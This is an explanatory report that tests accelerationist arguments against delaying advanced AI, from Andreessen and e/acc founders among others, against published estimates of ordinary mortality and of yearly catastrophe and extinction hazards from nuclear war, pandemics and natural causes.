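# Does delaying AI leave humanity exposed to other dangers? Accelerationist claims checked against published risk estimates

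## What does it mean to say that delaying AI costs lives?

Many researchers and campaigners want governments to slow or halt the development of the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) because they fear that people will lose control of it. In late 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, published a statement calling for a ban on superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds people at nearly all intellectual work. The ban would last until scientists broadly agree that developers can build superintelligence safely and the public strongly supports building it. More than 71,000 people had signed the statement by July 2026.

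Opponents of delaying AI argue that delay kills people too. Patients die who could have been saved by better medicine, nuclear war and new pandemics remain possible, and a sufficiently capable AI might end much of this. Accelerationists, who want technology to advance as fast as possible, argue along these lines. The philosopher Nick Bostrom does too, with qualifications, although his 2014 book *Superintelligence* did much to spread worry about AI.

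### Two claims in one slogan

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) describes two downsides of waiting in one sentence: 170,000 people die every day of disease, ageing and other misfortunes, and humanity still faces some risk of ruin. Both would be downsides of waiting, but the evidence for them is very different.

The claim about ordinary mortality starts from the roughly 62 million people who die each year (170,000 a day), or 0.76% of a world population of some 8.2 billion. We don't know how many of them AI would have saved, or when. A death in 2035, for example, can be attributed to delay only if AI would have prevented it by arriving on schedule. Someone would have had to find a treatment, regulators approve it, and the patient receive it in time. Bostrom himself points out, when discussing the systems that come shortly before general AI, that many new treatments must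 pass long clinical trials and then need more time to spread. So at today's death rate, 62 million is roughly the most deaths from ordinary mortality that a year's delay could cause, and the true figure may be much lower.

Another difficulty with counting lives is that someone whom a new drug saves from cancer at 70 will later die of something else, unless AI also stops ageing. Much of Bostrom's case depends on the hope that it would.

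No such count supports the claim about catastrophe. The 1918 influenza killed between 1% and 5% of the world's population, according to *Extinction of the human species* (ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2025), but even that was far smaller than the disasters at issue. Estimates of the yearly chance of something worse therefore have to come from models and expert judgement. People also expect a different kind of help from AI in this case. Bostrom imagines it advising on the consequences of large decisions, helping states avoid war and countering new bioweapons. A reader who expects AI to cure cancer but sees no way for it to restrain nuclear powers will accept the claim about ordinary mortality and reject the one about catastrophe.

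The harms also differ in how certain they are. People die of ordinary causes every day, so if the cures are real, a year's delay is certain to mean some preventable deaths. The same delay will most likely bring no global catastrophe, but it carries a small chance of an enormous one.

### Hazard rates

Statisticians report deaths per year, while forecasters mostly give the chance of a catastrophe per century, or "by 2100". The hazard rate puts the two on the same footing. It is the chance per year that an event happens, given that it has not happened yet. Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall (2019), in *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction*, use the standard formula for a hazard μ that stays the same every year. The chance P that the event happens within t years is then

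P = 1 − e^(−μt)

and the same equation, solved for μ, turns a chance over a period into a yearly rate:

μ = −ln(1 − P) / t

For example, the best-known estimate in the field comes from the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord, whose 2020 book *The Precipice* put the chance of an existential catastrophe over the next hundred years at 1 in 6. The chance of avoiding one is therefore 5 in 6. The natural logarithm of 5/6 is −0.182. Dropping the minus sign and dividing by 100 years gives an average hazard of about 0.18% a year, or roughly 1 in 550.

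Dividing 1/6 by 100 gives 0.17% a year, which is slightly too low. A disaster can strike for the first time in year 60 only if the previous 59 years passed without one, so the yearly rate must be a little higher to reach the same total. The error hardly matters here, but it grows with the risk, and a 50% chance over a century means 0.69% a year rather than 0.5%. A yearly rate can also be converted into a risk over a century. The Stern Review, a British government report on the economics of climate change, assumed an extinction risk of at most 0.1% a year, which comes to about 9.5% over a century, the figure in *Current Estimates for Likelihood of X-Risk?*.

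All of this assumes a constant hazard, but real hazards change over time. A person's chance of dying, for example, rises steeply with age. Anders Sandberg's *Survivorship curves and existential risk* raises the possibility that humanity's hazard also rises, as inventors add new dangerous technologies. If so, spreading a whole-century risk estimate evenly across the years overstates the risk in the next ten, which are the years a short delay exposes people to.

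### Expected deaths and three kinds of disaster

To compare a possible disaster with deaths that are certain to occur, analysts multiply the chance of the disaster by the number of people it would kill, which gives the expected deaths. If an event that would kill a tenth of humanity, or 820 million of 8.2 billion people, has a 0.1% chance of happening each year, the expected deaths are 820,000 a year. If the event would kill everybody, the figure is 8.2 million. Ordinary mortality is about 62 million a year. Expected deaths are an average over possible futures, so in nearly every year such an event kills no one. They also leave out people not yet born, who matter on the impersonal view but not on the person-affecting view.

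The calculation works only if the probability and the death toll describe the same event, and writers often get this wrong. Three categories of event are in common use. Two come from a 2022 forecasting tournament of subject experts and "superforecasters", generalists with a good record on short-range questions. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports on the tournament. The third category is Ord's.

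| Category | What counts | Estimate, all causes including AI | Hazard per year (own calculation) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe | More than 10% of humanity dies within five years | By 2100: superforecasters 9%, experts 20% | 0.12% and 0.29% |
| Extinction | Humanity ends or falls below 5,000 people | By 2100: superforecasters 1%, experts 6% | 0.013% and 0.079% |
| Existential catastrophe | Humanity loses its long-term potential for good | By 2120: Ord, 1 in 6 | 0.18% |

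The tournament percentages are medians from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*. The last column is −ln(1 − P)/T, where T is 78 years for the tournament (end of 2022 to end of 2100) and 100 years for Ord.

The superforecasters put the chance of catastrophe at about 9% and the chance of extinction at about 1%. Multiplying the 9% by the world's population therefore overstates the expected deaths, perhaps fivefold. Extinction would kill nearly everyone, but the other 8% covers events that might kill little more than a tenth of humanity, so the expected toll could be as low as 1.8% of the population. Adding the two probabilities is also a mistake, because the tournament's definition of catastrophe already includes any event that wipes out humanity within five years.

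Ord's category causes the most confusion. As Michael Aird explains in *Some thoughts on Toby Ord's existential risk estimates*, it covers extinction, a collapse from which civilisation never recovers, and a permanent dystopia. A dystopia need not cause any early deaths, so Ord's 1 in 6 estimate doesn't imply a fixed death toll. Yet the headline of *Is there really a 1 in 6 chance of human extinction* (2023), an article on the news site Phys.org, presents the estimate as the chance of extinction alone. Rose Hadshar, writing with the Forecasting Research Institute, warns that Ord's figures and the tournament's are not directly comparable, because his definition is broader and his period ends twenty years later.

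ÓhÉigeartaigh mentions a looser definition, in which the threshold for a global catastrophe is 10 million deaths. About that many people ordinarily die worldwide every two months.

Two cautions apply to the last column. First, the estimates include AI, which Ord puts at 1 in 10 out of a total risk of 1 in 6, so none of these rates is the background hazard, the yearly chance of disaster from causes other than AI. Second, the averages conceal a rise in yearly risk over time. The superforecasters put extinction by 2030 at 0.01%, which is about 0.001% a year over the eight years from the end of 2022. Reaching their 1% by 2100 takes about 0.014% a year from 2030 onwards. Medians from separate questions do not fit together exactly, but a more than tenfold gap is too large to ignore when considering a short delay.

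### Risk that accumulates and risk taken once

Asteroids, nuclear arsenals and dangerous germs pose a continuing threat to humanity, whereas the danger from launching a superintelligence would be concentrated in and around a single event. The EA Forum's *State vs. step risk* credits Bostrom with this distinction. A "state risk" grows with the time spent in a condition, so an asteroid is more likely to have hit the Earth by 2030 than by 2029. A "step risk", or transition risk, comes from changing to a new condition, and its size does not generally depend on how long the change takes.

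On a graph of humanity's chance of survival over time, a constant hazard produces a smooth decline. A transition produces a sudden drop, which Sandberg describes as an "impulse of hazard". If the drop is always the same size and the transition doesn't change later dangers, its timing doesn't affect the chance of surviving to some distant year. If the transition instead removes the other dangers, an earlier one is better, unless moving it forward makes the drop larger.

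The dispute over AI is about that last condition. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (McAleese, 2022) sets out both sides. Delay gives researchers more time for alignment, the work of making AI pursue the goals that people intend, and so may lower the transition risk. Meanwhile, the other risks keep accumulating, and hazardous technologies such as advanced nanotechnology may arrive before there is an AI to help contain them. Waiting doesn't help if safety research makes no progress in that time. Delay can even make the transition more dangerous. McAleese lists a "hardware overhang", a stock of computing power that builds up until someone suddenly puts it to use, as one thing that could raise the risk.

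Invented numbers show how the parts fit. Let the transition risk be 10% today and the background hazard of extinction 0.1% a year, and suppose a safe launch would remove the background hazard. Humanity's chance of coming through is the chance of surviving the wait multiplied by the chance of surviving the launch:

e^(−μT) × (1 − transition risk at launch)

With a 10% transition risk, launching AI immediately gives humanity a 90% chance of survival. If the launch is delayed ten years, humanity has a 99.0% chance of surviving other dangers in the meantime, so waiting improves the overall odds if research brings the transition risk below 9.1%, a fairly small reduction.

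The same calculation can be done for one living person, who also faces ordinary mortality of 0.76% a year on average. This brings the total hazard to 0.86% a year and the chance of living through the ten years to 0.918. (The average is a little low for this purpose, since everyone alive now will be ten years older by the end.) If a safe launch would also end ordinary mortality, waiting improves this person's chance of being alive after the launch only if the transition risk falls below 1.9%. Ordinary mortality accounts for the entire difference between this threshold and humanity's. Bostrom also has ordinary mortality in mind when he compares humanity to a heart patient deciding when to have a risky operation.

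Bostrom allows that superintelligence could arrive through many small advances and releases rather than on a single launch day. He treats it as one event because that makes the structure easier to see.

### What would be delayed

General AI, often called AGI, can do nearly all the intellectual work people do. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) define superintelligence as AI that is "vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks". Narrow AI does one kind of task, such as driving a car or predicting the shapes of proteins. The boundaries between these categories are not sharp, and Bostrom declines to draw a precise line between general AI and superintelligence because, he says, his argument does not depend on it.

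Current systems are well past narrow AI but still short of general AI. Bostrom (2026) also assumes that nobody can yet launch a full general AI.

"Delay" can also refer to several policies. One is slower development, so that general AI arrives later. Another is a pause after developers have a general AI but before they release it widely. A year of either would result in the same number of ordinary deaths, but Bostrom expects the pause to improve safety more, at least at first, because researchers could study the actual system instead of its weaker predecessors.

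Proposed bans on AI vary in scope. Bostrom describes a proposal by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, two of the most pessimistic writers on AI, for an open-ended global ban on advanced AI, the computing infrastructure behind it and research into better algorithms. That would probably hold back much medical AI as well. In *Keep the Future Human*, the physicist Aguirre (2023) wants to stop a narrower class of systems, those that combine high autonomy, generality and intelligence, and in the chapter *Engineering the future* he urges people to "build many other forms of AI". The Future of Life Institute likewise argues, in the announcement of its statement, that AI tools could still help to solve pressing problems.

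Under this smaller ban, the lives lost are those that general AI would have saved and narrow AI cannot. Bostrom doubts that the systems just short of general AI would cut death rates quickly. But he accepts that narrow AI might produce an effective treatment for ageing, and that the best date for launching general AI could then be considerably later. Even the prospect of such a treatment could push that date back, because people who expect to live longer can wait longer.

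## What do accelerationists and techno-optimists claim?

*The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (Andreessen, 2023) is probably the bluntest statement of the case against delay. The investor Marc Andreessen writes that any deceleration of AI will cost lives, and that a death the delayed AI could have prevented is "a form of murder". He makes no exception for any kind of AI. He published the manifesto in October 2023 on the website of Andreessen Horowitz, the venture capital firm he co-founded, which has large stakes in AI companies.

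### Lives that AI would have saved

Andreessen bases this conclusion on his general belief that AI is a "universal problem solver". He thinks medicine is still in the stone age compared with what people and machines could achieve together. He writes that AI can fix scores of common causes of death, including car crashes, pandemics and friendly fire in war.

Andreessen's examples mix different kinds of danger. Car crashes are ordinary mortality, since they kill a few people at a time, every day. So is friendly fire, which kills far fewer. Pandemics are harder to classify, because a bad influenza season adds to ordinary mortality, but a pandemic far deadlier than that of 1918 would be a catastrophe. Andreessen doesn't say which kind of pandemic he means, how many people a slowdown would kill, how long it would have to last, or when the cures would otherwise have arrived.

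Read literally, the claim that any slowing of AI leads to deaths is very likely true, because so many people die every day that a useful AI tool arriving a week sooner would probably have saved someone. Calling the delay murder is justified only if blocking a rescue is as bad as killing, and if whoever slowed the AI had no good reason to think it would kill more people than it saved. Fortune (2023) raised this second point the day after the manifesto appeared, asking about the lives that AI could just as theoretically end. By Andreessen's reasoning, people who sped up AI would be guilty of murder if it did end lives.

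Andreessen can leave those lives out because he doesn't believe in the danger. He lists "existential risk" among the names of what he calls a sixty-year campaign to demoralise society, and he writes that people will always be the masters of technology. If he is right, the transition risk is zero, so waiting cannot reduce it and every year of delay is pure loss. His charge of murder depends on this claim, but he hardly argues for it.

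Andreessen has better support for the idea that technology saves lives. He credits the Green Revolution with solving starvation and vaccines with solving pandemics. According to diyhpl.us' *twitter spaces bayeslord v. pmarca* (2023), a set of notes on an online conversation with Andreessen that year, one participant compared most of human history to life in a nuclear winter, with starvation and death in childbirth as normal events, and said that technological progress, not fretting, had ended this. Few people who want to slow AI would deny these benefits, but they doubt that the next technology will resemble vaccines more than nuclear weapons, and the history of vaccines can't settle that question.

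### Societies that stop growing

Andreessen makes a different claim about death near the start of the manifesto, where he writes that societies, like sharks, must grow or die. He says growth comes from more people, more natural resources or better technology. He argues that only technology can sustain growth for ever, because populations in developed countries are shrinking and resource use has sharp limits. Without growth, he expects zero-sum thinking, then internal fighting, degradation, collapse and "ultimately death".

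This is a claim about catastrophe, since a society that dies would presumably take many of its members with it. Andreessen again gives no number or time span. His claim counts against delaying AI only if the delay would stop growth altogether, which a pause in general AI wouldn't obviously do. Economies grew without general AI before, and they could keep growing during a pause, though more slowly than accelerationists would like.

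Andreessen's reading of recent history also suggests that the process is slow. In the 2023 conversation, according to diyhpl.us, he said that stagnation had been society's main problem since the 1970s and had turned politics into a fight over a fixed pie. On that account, society has stagnated for about fifty years without collapsing. If stagnation does lead to death, a pause of a few years would bring society only slightly closer to it.

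### Effective accelerationism

The other speakers in that conversation included the founders of effective accelerationism (e/acc). They chose the name partly to tease effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and whose members often worry about AI. A Twitter user called Beff Jezos announced e/acc in May 2022, according to The New Atlantis' *Tech Strikes Back*. In late 2023 *Forbes* identified him as Guillaume Verdon, a physicist who had worked on quantum computing at Google and later founded Extropic, which designs AI hardware. Andreessen lists Jezos and his anonymous e/acc co-founder, bayeslord, first among the "patron saints" at the end of the manifesto.

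*Notes on e/acc principles and tenets* (Jezos and bayeslord, July 2022) sets out the reasoning that leads from energy to survival. It begins with the physicist Jeremy England's theory of dissipative adaptation, which holds that matter with a steady supply of energy, such as the Earth receives from the sun, tends to rearrange itself to capture more of that energy and release it as heat. Living things do this far better than rocks, and those that copy themselves do it better still. Intelligence helps them find more energy. Jezos and bayeslord extend the idea to companies, states and markets, and treat capitalism as a form of intelligence that moves resources to wherever they are most useful.

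Jezos and bayeslord also argue that when conditions change, a system with many variants is more likely to contain one that fits. They cite Fisher's fundamental theorem of natural selection, which in their version states that the average fitness of a population changes at a rate proportional to the variance in fitness among its members. They argue that regulators reduce variety because they want a world simple enough to control, so a heavily regulated civilisation adapts more slowly. They add that most free energy lies beyond the Earth, so life and intelligence must eventually spread there to last. They conclude that keeping humanity in a static equilibrium is "a recipe for catastrophic failure".

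Verdon repeated the argument in a long interview in December 2023, Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Guillaume Verdon*. The options, he said, "are to grow or die". He measures growth on the Kardashev scale, which ranks civilisations by the energy they command. A Type I civilisation produces as much power as all the sunlight that reaches the Earth, a Type II civilisation uses the whole output of the sun, and a Type III civilisation uses that of a galaxy. Fridman read out four goals from another of the founding posts:

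- more energy, in the short term mainly from nuclear fission
- policies that raise population and economic growth
- general AI, which the post describes as the greatest "force multiplier" in history
- transport to other planets and stars

The most persuasive version of this argument doesn't depend on the physics. A civilisation with plentiful energy and settlements on several planets could survive an asteroid or plague that would wipe out one confined to Earth. If general AI is the quickest way to get there, delaying it prolongs the period in which a single disaster could kill everyone.

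### What "grow or die" would have to mean

Fisher's theorem supports their argument less than Jezos and bayeslord suppose. It describes a population whose less successful members leave fewer descendants. The population can survive those failures, but humanity has only one civilisation. Verdon accepted part of this in the 2023 conversation. According to notes published by diyhpl.us, he said that more variance means more potential for bad outcomes as well as good ones, but he thought the trade-off worthwhile. It may be for start-ups, where investors lose a little on most and gain a lot on a few, but it is much harder to defend when one bad outcome could end civilisation.

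The missing time span matters even more. Jezos and bayeslord write that an adaptive system overtakes a static one on "sufficiently long timescales", without saying how long. Suppose that a civilisation standing still has an even chance of failing within N years, at a constant hazard. A ten-year standstill then carries a risk of

1 − 2^(−10/N)

which comes to 6.7% if N is 100 years, 0.69% if N is 1,000 years and 0.07% if N is 10,000 years (own calculation). A believer in "grow or die" could hold any of these views, yet the cost of the same pause differs almost a hundredfold between the first and the last. All three figures are also generous to the argument. A pause in one technology is not a standstill, and waiting costs the full amount only if general AI would have removed the danger as soon as it arrived.

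Verdon is unlikely to supply the number, because he distrusts such estimates. When Fridman asked for his p(doom), the probability that AI kills all or most people, he declined to give one. He said that evolution has biased people towards imagining frightening futures, and that in a chaotic system small uncertainties grow exponentially until prediction fails. He asks people who expect doom to lay out the chain of events and give each event a probability.

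That is a reasonable request, but Verdon has not met it for his own forecast. If the world is too chaotic to predict that AI will destroy humanity, it is also too chaotic to predict that humanity will die out if it slows down. Verdon answers that the laws of physics are the one reliable guide and that they favour systems that grow. Even if they do, we can infer at most what kind of system is likely to exist in the distant future, not the yearly risk of extinction in the 2030s.

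He does take one catastrophe seriously. He told the Lex Fridman Podcast that one of the biggest existential risks is that a few companies allied with a government will control AI, which could end in permanent authoritarian control. He thinks heavy regulation makes this more likely because large companies write the rules to suit themselves. The worry goes back to the movement's beginnings. Bayeslord recalled being alarmed by a 2019 paper by Bostrom on the fragility of civilisation, because he took it to recommend world government and universal surveillance.

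The accelerationists' most specific claim about catastrophe, which differs from their claim about stagnation, is that the way governments would enforce a slowdown would cause harm. The size of that harm depends more on the policy's design than on the length of the delay. Like the dystopia in Ord's category, it may not involve any early deaths.

### Who or what survives

Accelerationists who speak of survival do not always mean the survival of people. Jezos and bayeslord write that e/acc has "no particular allegiance" to the biological substrate, meaning they don't mind whether intelligence runs on neurons or silicon. Verdon was more explicit in a 2026 interview with the physicist Stephen Hsu for the podcast Manifold. He said that people who stay biological and unchanged will gradually become less fit and die out. The alternatives he gave were to alter their biology quickly, perhaps with guidance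 from machines, or to merge with machines. He expects people to try all of these, and he expects some machines to have no tie to humanity.

Verdon hopes for a partnership between humans and machines in which neither lives off the other. But he is trying to prolong civilisation, and he wants to be impartial about whether it consists of humans or machines. If machines flourished and the last human died, the forecasters in Karger's tournament would record an extinction, while a strict follower of e/acc might see a success. So "grow or die" supports the claim that delay endangers people only if growth through AI preserves people as well as intelligence, which those who want to slow AI dispute.

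### Statements from 2026

These ideas still circulate. Andreessen's firm began 2026 by reposting an October 2023 episode of its podcast in which Horowitz and Andreessen (2023) discuss the manifesto. In the Manifold interview, Verdon linked the two kinds of death more closely than he had before. He wants AI to save lives, and he wants people to apply it to biotechnology so that they live longer and in better health. He also said there is "no doubt" that civilisation must advance technologically to persist, and described the loss from stopping AI now as too large to estimate.

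The two halves of this claim need different evidence. The first is true if AI finds treatments that doctors would otherwise have found later or never. The second could still be false in that case, because a civilisation of healthy people can have a nuclear war. Verdon also said that nobody has the power to stop progress. If that's right, a campaign for delay can't cause deaths that earlier AI would have prevented, because AI will arrive anyway. Campaigners could at most make the journey more painful, which is roughly what he went on to accuse them of.

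He also argued that fear of a catastrophe helps to cause it. People who dwell on engineered viruses begin to explore dangerous designs, he said, and then one escapes from a laboratory. Such research does carry a risk of accidents. But to make this an argument against caution about AI, he would need to show that the research causes more harm than it prevents and that the same is true of AI safety work, and he offered no figures for either.

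The only claim with a time span comes from someone outside the movement. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, thinks AI could produce a hundred years of medical progress in ten, according to Open Magazine's *Can AI Deliver 100 Years of Medical Progress in 10?* He expects it to speed up drug design, cancer genetics and scientific research generally. His claim concerns ordinary mortality and is specific enough to use.

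A hundred years of progress in ten means progress at ten times the usual speed. If the fast decade starts a year late, medicine makes one year's worth of progress in that year instead of ten. From then until the undelayed decade would have ended, patients receive medicine that is nine ordinary years behind what they would have had (own calculation: 10 × 1 − 1 = 9). That is a substantial loss, but the number of deaths it means depends on how far nine years of progress lower the death rate, and on whether trials, factories and hospitals can keep up with the laboratories. The calculation assumes that research runs at full speed from the first day.

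Amodei nevertheless wants AI developers to slow down. In September 2026 he called on the industry to give safety measures time to catch up, as ABC News' *Anthropic CEO says AI industry needs to slow down for safety* (2026) reported. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk backed him, according to Gulf News' *Anthropic boss calls for AI slowdown, Altman and Musk agree*. Amodei is perhaps more hopeful about medicine than anyone else quoted here, but he reaches the opposite conclusion from Andreessen because he believes that misuse and loss of control are serious risks. Someone who thinks that the transition risk is real and that time would reduce it can therefore expect very large medical benefits from AI and still favor slowing down.

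### The claims by type of death

None of these speakers uses the tournament's definition of catastrophe, so the second column is partly a matter of judgement.

| Claim | Type of death | Number or time span |
|---|---|---|
| Slowing AI costs lives (Andreessen) | Mostly ordinary mortality; the example of pandemics runs the two together | None |
| AI could bring a century of medical progress in a decade (Amodei, in Open Magazine) | Ordinary mortality | Ten years; no number of deaths |
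| A society without growth collapses and dies (Andreessen) | Catastrophe | None |
| A static civilisation fails (Jezos and bayeslord) | Catastrophe, though not necessarily counted in human deaths | "Sufficiently long timescales" |
| Restrictions concentrate power over AI (Verdon, on the Lex Fridman Podcast) | Catastrophe, possibly without early deaths | None |
| AI extends lives, and civilisation must advance to persist (Verdon, on Manifold) | Runs the two together | None |

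Speakers who don't distinguish everyday deaths from deaths in a catastrophe can make the catastrophe seem more certain than it is, because everyday deaths are certain. They can also make a modest medical delay seem like a threat to the species, because the catastrophe would be so large.

### Does anyone want to slow medical AI?

Journalists immediately objected that Andreessen was attacking a position nobody held. Fortune asked whether anyone was seriously calling for a deceleration of AI in science and medicine, and 404 Media accused him of fighting a straw man. The objection was slightly too strong, because a few people do reject the technology more broadly, as Fortune admitted. Meredith Whittaker, the president of the messaging service Signal, sees no positive use for generative AI, the kind that produces text and images. But most proposals have a narrower target. Those of the Future of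 Life Institute and Aguirre, like the slowdown Amodei called for in 2026, are aimed at superintelligent systems.

Accelerationists can reply that a general restriction slows medical AI even if nobody intends it to. Andreessen's description of AI as a universal problem solver supports this reply. If the same model writes software and designs drugs, a government can't hold back one use without the other. To exempt "medical AI", officials would have to guess in advance which research will turn out to be medical. Jezos and bayeslord don't believe that officials can foresee how a complex system will respond to their rules, and they argue that over-regulation suppresses variety and so delays the most useful technologies.

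Andreessen's favourite precedent is nuclear power. He writes that President Nixon called in 1973 for a thousand nuclear plants by 2000 and that America never built them. He blames the precautionary principle, which puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to do something new, and thinks this may have been the worst mistake Western society made in his lifetime. In his telling, the example shows how fear of one use of a technology can deprive people of the benefits of another. It doesn't show that every restriction has this effect, and he doesn't estimate how many lives were lost.

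The reply is strongest against the open-ended ban that Yudkowsky and Soares propose, because medical researchers depend on the same computing infrastructure and algorithms. A ban on superintelligence alone could still lead to deaths, but only those that nothing short of superintelligence would have prevented in time. Car crashes are a poor example of such deaths, since driving is a task for narrow AI. Ageing is a better example, but it isn't one of the three Andreessen gives.

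## How large are the catastrophic risks that do not come from AI?

Accelerationists warn that a civilisation that stops advancing will fail, but they don't say how likely this is in any given year. Other writers have estimated the chance of disasters that could bring a civilisation down, such as nuclear war, pandemics, asteroid impacts and volcanic eruptions. They can base estimates for natural disasters on fossils, craters and the history of epidemics. Hardly any such evidence exists for nuclear war or engineered pandemics, so those estimates rest mostly on judgement. The estimates for catastrophe are fairly close, but those for extinction differ by far more than tenfold.

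### A tournament about the year 2100

Karger and colleagues ran the largest attempt to collect such judgements, the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, from June to October 2022. Of the 169 participants, 89 were superforecasters and 80 were experts in fields such as AI, nuclear weapons and biology. They first made forecasts alone, then joined teams, where they debated the questions, wrote up their reasoning and could revise their forecasts. The organisers offered prize money for accurate forecasts and persuasive explanations.

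Nobody can check a forecast about 2100 in time to reward it, so the organisers used reciprocal scoring for questions that run past 2030. As Hadshar explains, participants gave their own forecasts and also predicted those of the other experts and superforecasters, and the most accurate predictions of others' forecasts scored highest. The hope is that people who weigh evidence well can also work out what other careful people will conclude. There is some evidence that people who score well this way are also good at short-range forecasting, but nobody knows whether they are also good at forecasting 2100. The method also rewards people for knowing their colleagues. Superforecasters outscored experts because they were better at predicting other superforecasters, a small group who often discuss forecasts with each other.

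The median superforecaster put the chance of a catastrophe by 2100 at 4% from nuclear weapons and 0.05% from natural causes other than disease. For extinction, the figures were 0.074% and 0.0043%. Adding the superforecasters' medians for natural and engineered pathogens gives 1.8% for catastrophe and about 0.012% for extinction.

The pathogen estimates received less scrutiny than the rest. The organisers feared that discussing how pathogens might kill billions could inspire an attack, so they put these questions in a separate survey, where participants did not work in teams or give written reasons.

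Specialists were more worried. The median nuclear expert put the probability of catastrophe from nuclear weapons at 8% and of extinction at 0.55%, according to the Forecasting Research Institute. The biology experts' medians were 3.85% for catastrophe and 1.01% for extinction, as Williams reports in *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?* Both samples were small, with 13 nuclear experts and seven biology experts.

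### Ord's estimates and the yearly rates

In *The Precipice*, Ord puts the chance of an existential catastrophe by 2120 at 1 in 1,000 from nuclear war, 1 in 30 from engineered pandemics, and 1 in 10,000 each from natural pandemics and from all other natural causes. If the dangers are independent, their hazards add up, so taking AI's 1 in 10 out of his total of 1 in 6 leaves

ln(6/5) − ln(10/9) = 0.077

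over the century. That is a chance of about 7%, or a hazard of 0.077% a year (own calculation).

Engineered pandemics make up nearly half of Ord's 7%. Most of the rest has no definite cause, since he assigns 1 in 30 to unforeseen dangers and 1 in 50 to a mix of other human-made ones. (His parts add up to slightly more than his total, but as ÓhÉigeartaigh notes, he means them to show only the right order of magnitude.) Anyone who uses the whole 7% to argue against delay assumes that AI would protect people even from dangers that nobody has yet described.

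The table shows each of these estimates as a yearly hazard, calculated for this report in the same way as in the earlier table of totals, with the original chance in brackets.

| Outcome and cause | Superforecasters, by 2100 | Specialists, by 2100 | Ord, by 2120 (existential catastrophe) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe: nuclear weapons | 0.052% (4%) | 0.11% (8%) | – |
| Catastrophe: pathogens | 0.023% (1.8%) | 0.050% (3.85%) | – |
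| Catastrophe: other natural causes | 0.00064% (0.05%) | – | – |
| Catastrophe: sum of these rows | 0.076% | 0.16% | – |
| Extinction: nuclear weapons | 0.00095% (0.074%) | 0.0071% (0.55%) | 0.0010% (0.1%) |
| Extinction: pathogens | 0.00015% (0.012%) | 0.013% (1.01%) | 0.034% (3.3%) |
| Extinction: other natural causes | 0.000055% (0.0043%) | – | 0.00010% (0.01%) |
| Extinction: climate change | – | – | 0.0010% (0.1%) |
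| Extinction: everything except AI | 0.0012% (sum of rows) | 0.020% (sum of rows) | 0.077% (7.4%) |

Superforecasters' and specialists' estimates of the risk of catastrophe differ by only about a factor of two. Their estimates of extinction risk are much further apart. The specialists' estimate is 17 times as high as the superforecasters', and Ord's is more than 60 times as high as the superforecasters'.

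Ord's hazard for existential catastrophe (0.077%) is almost the same as the superforecasters' hazard for catastrophe (0.076%). This is a coincidence, and neither figure supports the other because they describe different outcomes.

### What fossils and craters rule out

For natural extinction there is evidence that doesn't depend on anyone's opinion. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues asked how high the natural hazard could be, given that people are still here. *Homo sapiens* has existed for at least 200,000 years. If natural causes had a 1 in 14,000 chance of wiping out the species each year, its chance of lasting that long would have been

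e^(−200,000/14,000)

which is less than one in a million. A hazard that high is almost certainly wrong. At 1 in 87,000 a year the chance of surviving would have been about 1 in 10, so Snyder-Beattie and colleagues treat that rate as an upper limit in which they have modest confidence. If they count the whole genus *Homo*, which is about two million years old, the limit drops to 1 in 870,000. The method covers every natural cause at once, including any that scientists have yet to discover.

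Correcting for survivorship bias changes the limit by less than a factor of two in Snyder-Beattie and colleagues' basic model. The bias is possible because only a species that survived can study its own fossils, so a long record might be a matter of luck. To test this, they assumed that some further step, such as language or science, had to happen before anyone could study the record. If the hazard were high and the timing of that step were left to chance, most of the few survivors would have taken the step early and would look back on a short history, whereas ours is long.

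The record would be uninformative only if science needed close to 200,000 years to develop, with almost no chance of arriving sooner. They find this implausible, partly because people in some parts of Africa were making art and advanced tools more than 100,000 years before such behaviour became widespread in Europe.

The judgements in the table mostly fall within these limits. The superforecasters' figures for all natural causes, including natural disease, come to about 1 in 1.3 million a year (own calculation), which is below the strictest limit. Ord's come to about 1 in 500,000, which is below the limit for our species but above the one for the whole genus.

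The limits apply only to dangers that have not grown since prehistory. A natural disease can now spread by aeroplane, and a government might mistake a small asteroid for a nuclear attack. According to ÓhÉigeartaigh, the risk researcher Seth Baum has criticised the estimate for leaving out these ways in which modern civilisation is more fragile than earlier bands of hunters.

Catastrophe needs to be checked separately from extinction, because an event can kill a tenth of humanity without threatening the species. Asteroids at least a kilometre wide hit the Earth about once every 500,000 years, which is a 1 in 5,000 chance per century. Astronomers have worked out the paths of 95% of them, and the estimated chance of an impact in the coming century has fallen to 1 in 120,000, roughly what one would expect if only the untracked 5% still posed a danger.

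Volcanoes are harder to assess. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues cite two estimates of how often eruptions throw out more than 1,000 cubic kilometres of material, once every 1.1 million years and once every 17,000 years. The second is a 0.0059% chance per year, about nine times the superforecasters' figure for all natural catastrophes other than disease. If that estimate is right, the superforecasters' figure implies that at most about one such eruption in nine would kill a tenth of humanity (own calculation). They may be right, since archaeologists have found that communities in South Africa thrived both before and after the Toba eruption 74,000 years ago, the most severe in two million years.

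### Epidemics

Epidemics have killed a large share of humanity several times. In the tournament, most teams started with the historical rate at which a disease kills more than 1% of the world's population within five years. Williams reports that they usually put this rate at 0.3% to 0.35% a year, though some went as low as 0.1% or as high as 0.5%, depending on which centuries they counted and which old death tolls they believed. A rate of 0.3% would give a 21% chance of such an epidemic by 2100.

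The superforecasters' median estimate for natural diseases was 3.63%, and the biology experts' was 8.14%. Most forecasters thought the risk was now lower than the historical rate because of vaccines, antibiotics and disease surveillance. One team noted that many of the worst epidemics happened when an old disease reached people with no immunity to it, as smallpox did in the Americas. Travellers have since carried most diseases everywhere, so a similar epidemic would need a new germ.

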